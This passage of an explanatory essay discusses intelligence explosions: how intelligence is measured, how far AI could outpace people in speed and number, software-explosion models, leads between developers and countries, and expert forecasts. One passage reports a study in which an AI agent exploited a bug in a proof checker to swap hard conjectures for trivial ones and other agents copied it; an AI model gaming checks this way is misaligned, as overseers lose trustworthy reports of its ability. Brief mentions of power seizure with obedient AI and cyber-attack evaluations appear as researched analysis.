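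| 100 | 64% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 200 | 76% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 to 1 |
| 800 | 99% | 100 to 1 |
| 1,200 | 99.9% | 1,000 to 1 |

The best human chess players have ratings a little above 2,800, and the best programs, which are rated on a separate list, have ratings of roughly 3,600. Taken at face value, the 800-point gap means that a world champion could expect to score about one point in a hundred games against the best program. The true gap is uncertain because top programs play almost all of their rated games against other programs, so the two lists do not share a scale. Direct matches would help little, because the human would lose nearly every game whether the gap was 800 points or 1,200.

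### Felten's chess argument

In a 2018 post for Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten used chess ratings to argue against an intelligence explosion. The ratings of chess programs rose in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, even though computing power and the efficiency of algorithms both grew exponentially.

Felten then asks what would happen if designing intelligent machines were like chess. Each doubling of a machine's intelligence would add only a fixed amount to its performance as a designer, so the rate of improvement would be proportional to the logarithm of intelligence. Intelligence would grow only slightly faster than linearly. In the terms used earlier, the growth exponent would be close to 0, and each doubling would take almost twice as long as the last. Felten finds such diminishing returns very plausible,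 although he says nobody can be sure.

His argument depends on the Elo rating being the right measure of skill. Ord explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, the playing strength in the table's last column. If one player is ten times as strong as another, the odds of winning are 10 to 1 and the gap is 400 points. If a program gains 50 points a year, it is correct to say either that its rating grows linearly or that its strength grows exponentially, by 33% a year. After 30 years, its rating is 1,500 points higher and it is about 5,600 times as strong.

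The same change of scale alters the growth rate in Felten's model. If his "intelligence" is a quantity like an Elo rating, the corresponding strength grows slightly faster than exponentially, although the machines are the same. Ord adds that if a quantity reaches infinity on a certain date, its logarithm does too. In Felten's model, neither intelligence nor strength ever reaches infinity.

The straight line in chess ratings is not evidence of diminishing returns, because it depends on the choice of scale. Felten could still be right that such returns would make machine design slow. Whether a feedback loop would accelerate depends on how much more AI research a better system gets done, which chess ratings do not measure.

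### An order without a unit

Most people would agree that a chimpanzee is more intelligent than a mouse and a person more intelligent than a chimpanzee, but not on how much more. Biologists sometimes use the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. Slate Star Codex gives values of 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for people. The gap between mouse and chimpanzee is larger if we divide these values (5 times against 3 times), but the gap between chimpanzee and person is larger if we subtract them (5 units against 2).

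The disagreement over Einstein comes from the same problem. When Yudkowsky showed his diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told him that Einstein should be far off to the right. In the comments at Overcoming Bias, Anna Salamon suggested measuring either the effort needed to design a mind or what that mind can accomplish. Einstein and the village idiot are close together in design effort, because evolution took far longer to produce the difference between people and chimpanzees than the difference between the two men. They may still be far apart in what they can accomplish, since only Einstein could have discovered general relativity.

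Yudkowsky agreed that his claim is less obvious on the second scale but objected that accomplishments also depend on opportunity. If one of two identical Einsteins spent his life in an asylum while the other did physics, their records would look completely different.

Even the ranking of two minds is uncertain when they are good at different things. A language model may have more medical knowledge than any doctor but be worse than a child at learning a new game. Ranking them requires deciding how much each ability counts, and Ord notes that researchers disagree about whether intelligence means having abilities or acquiring them efficiently.

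Measures of single abilities have no natural unit either. If a system improves from 99% to 99.9% correct answers, its score rises by less than one percentage point, but it now makes one mistake in a thousand tasks instead of one in a hundred. At 100%, the number of tasks between mistakes becomes infinite, although the system has only become perfect at one kind of task. The claim that a future AI will be a thousand times as intelligent as a person therefore has no definite meaning, unlike the claim that it will do a research team's yearly work in a day, which people could check.

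## How large the gap between machines and people could become

We can count minds and measure their speed, so we can calculate how far machines might get ahead of people in number or speed. Quality of thought has no unit, so the best available substitutes are what a system could accomplish and how much effective compute its developers used to make it.

### Speed

Most neurons in the human brain fire no more than about 200 times a second, while the clock of an ordinary computer chip ticks about 2 billion times a second. By this comparison, circuits are 10 million times as fast as neurons.

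Current language models write about 30 times as fast as people speak, so they are far from thinking 10 million times as fast as people. They write in tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Companies typically run their large models at roughly 50 to 200 tokens a second, although specialised chips can run some models about ten times as fast. At 100 tokens a second, a model writes 75 words a second, compared with about 2.5 for a person speaking.

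Circuits lose most of their speed advantage because each token takes so much work. At 100 tokens a second, the clock ticks 20 million times per token. In that time, the chips have to compute perhaps a hundred layers of the network in sequence and fetch the model's parameters from memory. If the model uses 100 billion one-byte parameters for each token, memory that delivers 8 trillion bytes a second needs 12.5 milliseconds to supply them. This limits the model to 80 tokens a second, however fast the chip can calculate. Splitting the model across several chips raises the limit, but the chips then have to exchange results at every layer. In the brain, some 86 billion slow neurons work at the same time, and the connections between them both store information and process it.

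Models have a much bigger lead in reading. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues note in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that current models can take in several books within seconds. A person needs about six hours to read a 90,000-word book, so a model that reads it in five seconds is about 4,300 times as fast. A model can process all the words in parallel because they already exist, whereas each word it writes depends on the words before it.

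None of these figures compares thinking speeds directly. Models often write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. If a model needs 30 times as many words as a person to reach the same conclusion, its speed advantage is gone. But it can work 168 hours a week instead of 40, which multiplies the work it can do in a week by about four.

### Number

The number of machine minds could grow much faster than their speed. Genewein and colleagues multiply three trends from the past decade to estimate how fast the world's effective compute is growing:

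| Source of growth | Each year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| More computation per dollar | 1.5 times | 58 times |
| More spending on chips | 2.5 times | 9,500 times |
| More efficient algorithms | 3 times | 59,000 times |
| All three together | 11.25 times | 32 billion times |

They round 11.25 down to a factor of 10 a year, which compounds to a factor of 10 billion (10^10) in a decade. For every copy of an AI system that companies can run today, they could then run more copies than there are people on Earth. In another estimate they cite, the AI population grows by a factor of about 25 a year.

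None of the three trends has depended on a strong feedback loop. Computation per dollar has risen for six decades, investors have decided how much to spend on chips, and people have done nearly all the research behind the better algorithms. If algorithms stopped improving, the first two trends would still multiply computing power by about 550,000 in ten years.

But spending cannot grow at this rate for a decade unless the economy also grows explosively. If companies spent $500 billion a year on AI chips today, growth of 2.5 times a year would take the figure past $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, within six years. A more cautious calculation leaves out the growth in spending. The other two trends multiply to 4.5 times a year, which Genewein and colleagues lower to 4. At that rate, the cost of a fixed amount of AI work falls by a factor of about a million over ten years.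 A job that takes $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 after six years and just under $1,000 after ten. AI systems could therefore vastly outnumber people even if recursive self-improvement stalled. A strong feedback loop would mainly speed up the third trend, and could later speed up the others through better chips and higher revenue.

These figures describe copies of today's systems. More capable systems may need far more computation to run, and companies will also use some of their chips for research and training. If effective compute grew 10-billion-fold but each copy of a better model needed a million times as much, companies could run only 10,000 times as many copies.

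Companies can also expand an AI workforce on demand. The number of researchers working to sustain Moore's law took about four decades to grow 18-fold. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers after 15 months, or after about two years without growth in spending. A company that already had enough chips for other purposes could switch them to research within hours.

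### Quality

Some problems hardly get easier with more workers. Suppose one person can try every combination of a four-digit lock in a day. A million people could open a ten-digit lock in the same time, but that lock has only six more digits. A locksmith who understands the mechanism might open either lock in a minute.

Genewein and colleagues similarly argue that in AI, trying every possibility fails on almost all realistic problems, and that progress comes from better assumptions and rules of thumb that narrow the search. More time, like greater numbers, helps only to a limited extent. Today's models do better when they can reason for longer, but their performance soon levels off.

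Groups of people achieve more than individuals partly because their members specialise. Copies of one model can work in parallel, but nobody knows how much they gain from specialising through different instructions and experience. Still, Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's systems, would not together amount to superintelligence.

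One definition of superintelligence requires a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, on virtually every kind of task that interests people. The system should also need no more than about a tenth of the time. Against 20,000 experts, it would have to achieve more in one year than they could with 200,000 years of combined labour. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they might spend the ten years building a superintelligence and let it solve the problem.

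This definition is useful because people could in principle check whether a system meets it, at least on particular problems. But it does not separate quality from speed and number. A million copies of an excellent scientist might meet it, and so might a single mind that understands things no scientist could. Either would leave people far behind, but the million copies might never solve problems that require an idea beyond any human-level mind.

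Genewein and colleagues also considered a stricter definition, under which the gap is so wide that a superintelligent system does no better with help from a large group of people than it does alone. They decided against it, partly because readers might conclude that people had become obsolete, even though someone would still have to decide which results are worth having.

The Legg-Hutter score, a formal measure of the quality of intelligence, averages a system's performance over every task that a computer could in principle set, with simpler tasks counting for more. A theoretical agent, AIXI, gets the highest possible score, far above any person's. However, no computer can run AIXI or calculate the score exactly, and simple programs that approximate AIXI need rapidly increasing computation for each further gain. The theory gives good reason to think that human intelligence is nowhere near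 the maximum, but it doesn't show how far a real machine could surpass people.

### Ten years of progress in one

Another way to express the gap is in years of AI progress. In 2025, Davidson and Houlden estimated how much progress better software alone could bring once AI had taken over all AI research. The model in their paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, has three main inputs:

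- how much faster software improves as soon as AI does all the research
- the return to research from then on
- how far software can improve before it reaches its limits

Running the model many times, with each input drawn at random from a range, gave an estimated 60% chance or so that more than three years of progress would fit into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would.

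A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, which came from both more chips and better algorithms. If effective compute grows tenfold in a normal year, three years of progress is a thousandfold increase and ten years is a 10-billion-fold increase. In a software explosion, the stock of chips is fixed, so the whole increase would have to come from better algorithms. Algorithms usually improve threefold a year, and at that rate a thousandfold gain would take 6.3 years and a 10-billion-fold gain would take 21 years. Software would therefore have to improve 21 times as fast as usual, on average, to fit ten years of progress into one.

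The next table shows how long software would take to produce the thousandfold gain in a simplified version of such a model. This version has no upper limit, and the pace changes after each doubling according to the return to research, as in Eth and Davidson's examples.

| Return to research | Software starts at 2 times its usual pace | 8 times | 32 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 17 years | 4.2 years | 13 months |
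| 1 | 3.2 years | 9 months | 10 weeks |
| 1.2 | 2 years | 6 months | 6 weeks |
| 3 | 10 months | 11 weeks | 19 days |

The initial pace changes every time in a given row by the same proportion. The return has a much larger effect on the time needed for ten years of progress, a 10-billion-fold gain, than on the time needed for a smaller gain. If software starts at 8 times its usual pace, a return of 1.2 produces that gain in less than nine months, about two and a half months after the thousandfold gain. A return of 1 produces it in 2.6 years, and a return of 0.7 takes thousands of years.

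If the return is above 1, the size of the explosion depends mostly on the limit. Each factor of ten by which software can still improve equals one year of progress, so the explosion would end after six years' worth of progress if the limit is a millionfold improvement, and after twelve if it is a trillionfold. The limit is also the input with the weakest evidence. To estimate it, Davidson asked people how far efficiency could improve beyond the level of the human brain, then had others review the results. In a comment on the paper, he called the estimates especially speculative and accepted that a much wider range could be reasonable, with more probability on very dramatic explosions. A wider range should also extend downwards, which would raise the chance of an explosion that ends early.

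The supply of chips could impose an earlier limit. Work by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that the most important algorithms help mainly at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which algorithmic efficiency counts only up to the amount of training compute available. If a company has 100 units of compute, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 multiplies capability by ten, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the company gets more chips. They also suggest that the real limit may be less strict, because researchers may have looked for algorithms that work best at large scale when they expected computing budgets to keep growing. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would have more reason to look for other kinds.

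By the conversion used earlier, ten years of progress in a single year would amount to a little over three jumps like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Even that would not make an AI 10 billion times as intelligent. Such jumps have been large, but nobody can say with confidence what three more would enable a system to do.

### Physical limits and hard problems

Physics limits how much any machine can compute. At room temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules, known as the Landauer limit. Today's AI chips use very roughly 10^−12 joules per arithmetic operation, enough to erase about 350 million bits at that limit. If an operation has to erase a few hundred bits, chips could become about a million times as efficient before reaching the limit. This is close to the six orders of magnitude that Davidson and colleagues allow for improvements in chip technology.

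The speed of light limits how closely a very fast collective could work together. A signal needs at least 67 milliseconds to reach the other side of the Earth. To a collective that thinks 30 times as fast as people, this would feel like two seconds. At a million times as fast, it would feel like 18 hours, so the members would have to be close together or work independently for long stretches.

Some problems stay hard for any mind. Suppose the only way to solve a puzzle is to check every combination of its parts, and each additional part doubles the number of combinations. A trillion times as much computation would let a machine handle only 40 more parts. Forecasts of chaotic systems improve just as slowly. If small errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise extend the forecast by about 20 days.

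In other tasks, people can already do as well as is possible. Anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and a superintelligence could do no better than draw against someone who has.

These limits don't help much in predicting the gap on practical problems, because a good approximation is often enough. Finding the shortest route for a van with hundreds of deliveries may take an impossible amount of computation, but ordinary software can quickly find a route that is only slightly longer. Genewein and colleagues add that for many problems, the only way to learn how good the best shortcut is may be to search for it. They conclude that nobody can now say whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or unify general relativity with quantum mechanics.

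### Experiments and missing data

Thinking faster does not speed up a chemical reaction or the growth of a tumour. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, with three years of analysis and planning and seven years of trials. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would still need seven years, making it only about 1.4 times as fast as the human team. A better mind could save more time by choosing a more promising drug or designing a shorter trial, so the quality of thinking can matter more than its speed in experimental work. Accurate simulations would also help, but researchers need experiments to find out whether a simulation is accurate.

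Data may also be scarce. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality human text to train on later this decade. AI systems can produce more data themselves, as AlphaGo Zero did by playing against itself, but training a model on its own unfiltered output can make it worse. Self-generated data works best when something other than the model, such as the rules of a game or a program that checks proofs, can separate good results from bad ones.

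AI systems learn mainly from ideas people have already had, a possible obstacle that Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier. They imagine training today's kind of model on the same amount of text, but with only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that this model could reason its way to general relativity without concepts such as universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

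This thought experiment does not show that the barrier exists. People also needed centuries of observation to get from Newton's predecessors to Einstein, so a fair comparison would let the AI make observations too. If the barrier is real, machines could far surpass people in speed, memory and number while being no better at forming new concepts. To get further, they would have to learn from experiments and raw measurements, which would limit their pace.

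Work that is better than any person's is also difficult to judge, and developers can't reliably improve a system if they can't tell which of two answers is better. Automatic checks may fail too. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which AI agents had to prove harder and harder mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected and tried to warn the organisers, but had no effective way to stop the cheating. In such a case, a score can keep rising while the system's ability stays the same.

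### A vast gap in some tasks and a small one in others

The obstacles so far affect some abilities much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad capabilities, which make it useful in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones, so an AI could keep getting better at making AI training efficient without getting much better at running a hospital.

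In this model, broad capabilities accelerate only if two terms add up to more than 1. The first is the strength of the feedback loop, and the second measures how the benefit of better algorithms changes as they improve. Suppose the first term is 1.2, so each doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes efficiency grow 15% faster. If each doubling also reduces the effect of later gains on broad capabilities by 19%, perhaps because data on the relevant tasks is running out, the second term is −0.3 and the sum is 0.9. After ten doublings, algorithms improve at four times their initial rate, while broad capabilities improve at half theirs.

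Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that progress would speed up beyond AI research, in all tasks where a computer can easily check the result, including much of mathematics and programming. They expect that this could solve long-standing mathematical puzzles and help chemists find new materials through computation, while messier fields progress slowly.

Recent achievements fit this pattern fairly well. Genewein and colleagues list hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI generated in a single batch, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. AI systems have also translated a program of 500,000 lines into another programming language in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. In each case, a computer can test much of the work. But developers also put more effort into tasks that are easy to score,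 and successes there are easier to recognise, so these examples may exaggerate how much better AI does when its work is easy to check.

If progress remains uneven across tasks, no single number will describe the gap between machines and people. An AI might do a century's worth of mathematics in a week and still be no better than an experienced teacher at working out why a pupil has stopped trying. People would keep an important role in work that combines both kinds of task, because the part that AI does badly would limit the overall result.

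But the unevenness might not last. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a system built only to raise benchmark scores could discover a way for models to learn from very few examples while they work. That would remove much of the data shortage holding back the broad capabilities, and the gap could then widen quickly in the tasks where it had been small.

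## Gaps between rival developers and countries

The feedback loop runs inside particular companies, so it could leave behind other companies and countries as well as people in general. A follower is four months behind if its best system today matches the leader's best system from four months ago. How much that lag matters depends on how fast the leader's systems are improving.

### What a four-month lead is worth

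If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it grows by a factor of 10^(4/12), or about 2.2, in four months. A developer with a four-month lead could run about 2.2 times as many copies of the same system, which is a useful but not overwhelming advantage.

Now suppose that automated research makes the leader's progress ten times as fast. If the follower stays four months behind, the gap becomes:

10^(10 × 4/12) = about 2,150

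Under the conversion that Cunningham and colleagues use for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), this is a gap of about 50 points, compared with only about 32 between the original GPT-4 and GPT-5.5. The tenfold speed-up is hypothetical, though. With the 1.9-fold acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic, a four-month lead would amount to a factor of about 4.3.

The calculation also assumes that the follower speeds up tenfold four months after the leader does, since otherwise it could not stay four months behind. Other responses give very different results:

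| What the follower does | Gap after one year | Lag after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds up tenfold on the same day as the leader | 2.2-fold | 12 days |
| Copies each of the leader's advances after one month | 6.8-fold | 1 month |
| Speeds up tenfold four months later | 2,150-fold | 4 months |
| Speeds up only fivefold, on the same day | 215,000-fold | 6 months |
| Continues at its old pace | 2 billion-fold | 11 months |

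If the leader and the follower both speed up on the same day, the lag shrinks from four months to 12 days, but the follower is no closer in capability. A shorter lag therefore doesn't always mean the follower is catching up.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous writer scaling01, distinguishes a backward-looking gap (how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level) from a forward-looking one (how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level). Published figures are usually for the backward-looking gap, because the forward-looking one requires a forecast. The two can differ widely. Suppose the leader speeds up tenfold, and four months later a follower still moving at the leader's old pace reaches the level the leader had when it sped up. The follower is then four months behind by the backward measure, but at its current pace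 it would need 40 months to reach the leader's current level.

This distinction also matters for proposals to slow AI down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Dario Amodei's argument that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. The relevant lead is the forward-looking one, which depends on how much the follower relies on the leader, because a rival that mostly copies the leader would slow down too. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

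A 2,150-fold gap might also be temporary. If both companies' algorithms eventually reach the same ceiling, a follower on the same path reaches it four months after the leader. The lasting effect then depends on what the leader can do in those months, such as buying up chips or sabotaging its rivals. Ord argues more generally in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the loop widens the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

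### How far behind the followers are

The best public data compare closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It calculated the lag for each day by finding the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better on the ECI than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag between 2023 and October 2025 was three months.

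This test is lenient because an open-weight model can count as having caught up while its score is still slightly lower. If its score had to be higher, the lag would be six months. The average gap was 8 ECI points, or about seven months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year.

The true gap may be larger. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers put more effort into raising public scores, and that companies do not always release their best closed models. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that some outside providers run open-weight models badly, which could exaggerate the gap on private tests.

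The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a narrower ability, how well models can attack computer systems. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag of leading open-weight models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 from June 2026 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. No one was defending the simulated network, and AISI considers this result weaker evidence because it used few such networks.

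AISI also warns that its figures cannot be used to predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. A joint test with AISI's American counterpart, CAISI (2026), suggests that open-weight models had not matched them by July. The Chinese model Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 in the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. In a separate test on 41 flaws in Chrome, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the leading models did so on about 20.

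Estimates from the autumn of 2026 of how far open-weight and Chinese models lag behind the leading models range from three to nine months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 in October. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, which showed a lag of about seven months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an estimate that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. It also gives scores on another index of 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Kimi K3.1 Pro could be only three months behind despite this wide difference in scores if the leading models jumped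 ahead recently.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The figures for open-weight and Chinese models overlap heavily because many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

A model that is months behind can still be far cheaper to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task with Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated a cost of $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so the same budget would pay for about 45 times as many runs of the Chinese model. A developer or country with a weaker model may therefore be able to complete more tasks than the leader, if the tasks are easy enough.

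### How followers catch up

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power stay close to them. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

Developers who are behind can catch up by copying ideas. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length, several companies built their own reasoning models within months, some with several times less training computation. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months, although little information about it was public. Even knowing that something is possible helps, because a company can then put its effort into a method it knows will work.

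Researchers also take ideas with them when they change jobs, but they move in both directions. Some leave OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral AI, while the richest companies hire researchers away from everyone else. Epoch estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. Leaders can also read what followers publish, so published ideas help both.

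Learning from a rival's outputs helps the follower more. In distillation, a company collects answers from a stronger model and trains its own model on them. DeepSeek trained models from Alibaba's Qwen family on the outputs of its own R1 model. A version with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems from a mathematics contest, compared with 79.8% for R1. A version with 1.5 billion parameters solved only 28.9%, so a small model's size limits how much it can learn this way.

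About 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough for this, and Epoch thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. Anthropic says Chinese companies have world-class researchers but too little computing power, and that they stay close through distillation and loopholes in export controls. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it is not a neutral source. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* reports that an American official made a similar accusation against Moonshot, which makes Kimi. Several leading Chinese companies deny relying on distillation.

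Epoch's rough guess is that distillation gives a follower several times more capability for its computing power, but does not make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. The measured lags are consistent with this. Effective compute grows tenfold a year, so a tenfold disadvantage alone would put a follower a year behind. The actual lag is four to seven months, which suggests that copying and greater efficiency are together worth a factor of roughly 2.6 to 4.6.

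Theft could close a gap faster than anything else. A model with a trillion one-byte parameters fits on a one-terabyte drive, and a thief who has enough chips can run it without having to train it. But the thief gets only one version, which would be 2.2-fold behind after 12 days if the leader were progressing ten times as fast as today.

### How leaders pull further ahead

A strong feedback loop could weaken distillation when followers need it most. A company may earn more by keeping its best system for its own research, and followers can't learn from the outputs of a model they can't use. METR's review of Anthropic covered three models that the company had not released. If a company uses a model internally for three months before release, a rival that seems four months behind based on public models may be seven months behind, unless it also holds models back.

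Secrets are hard to keep while people do the research. OpenAI's announcement of o1 included a graph showing that the model did better with more time to think, and according to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), this graph alone made such models much easier to reproduce. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong post replies that leaks and spying would become far rarer once AI systems did all the research, because no person would know the secrets and a company deep into an intelligence explosion could defend itself better against hackers. This is plausible, but the secrets would then be in a few files, so one successful break-in could reveal all of them.

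Copying also takes time, even when nothing is secret. Epoch points out that a follower who understood a new model on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own. In that time, the leader gains a factor of 1.8 at today's pace, and about 320 at ten times that pace. Followers could keep up only if their training runs became much shorter.

Computing power probably matters most. The leaders can run more copies of the best AI systems on their own research. Epoch thinks this helps them only modestly so far but will probably help more within a few years, which could widen the capability gap even if the gap in computing power stayed the same. American companies are also building far larger data centres, while export controls limit the chips Chinese companies can buy. Tom's Hardware reports that the United States has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese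 companies elsewhere in Asia, and that Zhipu has allegedly delayed its releases as a result. Epoch thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, but is less sure about the period after that, when China may make more of its own chips.

Revenue strengthens this advantage, because the company with the best model can charge more and buy more chips. Followers can limit the advantage by offering a model that is nearly as good for less. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

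### The dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky

In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether a single AI project could pull ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could. Hanson also expected machine intelligence to make the economy grow much faster, but he thought many firms and countries would share in the growth.

Hanson's main argument was that progress mostly consists of many small innovations made in different places, so anyone who works alone misses everyone else's. Cities and industries also use their gains to grow further, but no city has outgrown the rest of the world, because cities trade with and copy one another. To outgrow the rest of the world, an AI project would have to find more improvements on its own than all its rivals could find and share.

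Yudkowsky replied that earlier inventions had left the inventor's brain unchanged, whereas an AI that improved its own design would use every gain to search for the next one. He also expected AIs with different designs to struggle to share what they had learned, so most of the gains would stay inside the project that made them. A small lead could then be decisive, just as a tiny difference in the number of neutrons determines whether a nuclear reaction grows or dies out.

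Burtsev's reproduction numbers, which came much later, make the disagreement more precise. If improvements die out within each company and grow only by spreading between companies, the result resembles Hanson's scenario. If they grow within one company faster than rivals can copy them, it resembles Yudkowsky's.

Events since 2008 have mostly supported Hanson on this point. Several companies compete at the frontier, followers stay within months of them, and no small project has overtaken the industry. Distillation also works between models with different designs, contrary to what Yudkowsky expected. Yudkowsky was closer to right about how to build AI. Hanson had praised Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense knowledge by hand, but a few general learning methods turned out to work far better. Those methods still need enormous amounts of text recording what millions of people knew,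 which fits Hanson's emphasis on accumulated knowledge.

None of this refutes Yudkowsky's main claim, which is about an AI that does most of the work of improving itself. People did nearly all AI research until recently, so the short lags show how quickly ideas spread when the feedback loop is weak. Followers may not be able to keep up if the loop becomes strong.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

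Forethought asks a similar question about national economies. At present, a lead in economic size does not widen by itself. If the American economy is eight times as large as the British one and both grow at the same percentage rate, it stays eight times as large.

This could change if AI and robots did all the work. A country could then use its output to build more workers, which would produce more output, and its growth rate would rise with its size. Suppose one economy starts out twice as large as another, and each has a percentage growth rate proportional to its output. By the time the larger has grown tenfold, the smaller has not yet doubled, and the larger is 11 times the size of the smaller. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

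Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow as one economy. If the United States, which produces about a quarter of world output, tried to grow alone, the other countries could form a bloc and outgrow it. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Forethought thinks this is plausible for a country that leads in AI, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the United States would produce 73% of the total. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

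But no country can make everything it needs. The United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could make advanced chips alone. Forethought replies that cutting off trade might temporarily reduce everyone's output to a third, which would leave the leader's share unchanged. If economies were doubling every year or faster, the leader would soon recover. It could also stop trading with the others gradually, or threaten to stop in order to negotiate better terms.

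Forethought considers the spread of technology a much stronger objection. Japan and China grew quickly in the twentieth century by adopting other countries' inventions, and followers could do the same with AI and robots. The leader's companies would help them. An American AI company could earn a great deal by showing workers in a German factory how to build better robots, but the robots would be in Germany, where they could build more robots. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so this would happen in many countries.

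To prevent it, a government would have to stop its companies from making highly profitable sales and accept slower growth at home. Forethought thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the rest if it made such an effort, but is unsure whether it would. The effort is most likely to come from an alliance that already restricts exports. For example, the United States and its allies could extend their controls on AI chips to keep authoritarian countries behind. A small group that had seized power could also make the effort, with obedient AI systems running the government.

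An economic lead would still be temporary if the leader ran out of new technology to discover, because the others could then catch up. Forethought argues that the leader might first take resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest could make its lead permanent. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could claim much more than 60% of these resources.

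A single company would find it harder to outgrow the world. It might hold a monopoly on the best AI for some months, but it would also need factories and machines. The world's stock of these is worth about $400 trillion. In Forethought's example, a company starts with $1 trillion of equipment and has nine months before a rival catches up. If the equipment could double itself every month, the company would have $512 trillion by then. With one doubling a year, which is Forethought's estimate for the period just after AI can do all human work, it would have only $1.7 trillion. Forethought later judged faster doubling more plausible if a software explosion came first. Even then, the company could expand this much only if its government didn't step in.

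## What specialists expect

How much a developer's lead matters depends on when AI takes over AI research and how much progress then speeds up. Nobody can measure either in advance, so several organisations have asked specialists for their judgement. The forecasts concern different events, because automated AI research, faster progress and a large gap in intelligence between machines and people need not happen at the same time.

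### When machines could do every task

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its latest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, using responses from December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied.

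The main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The table shows the year by which the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance of this.

| Answers collected | Respondents | 50% chance by | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

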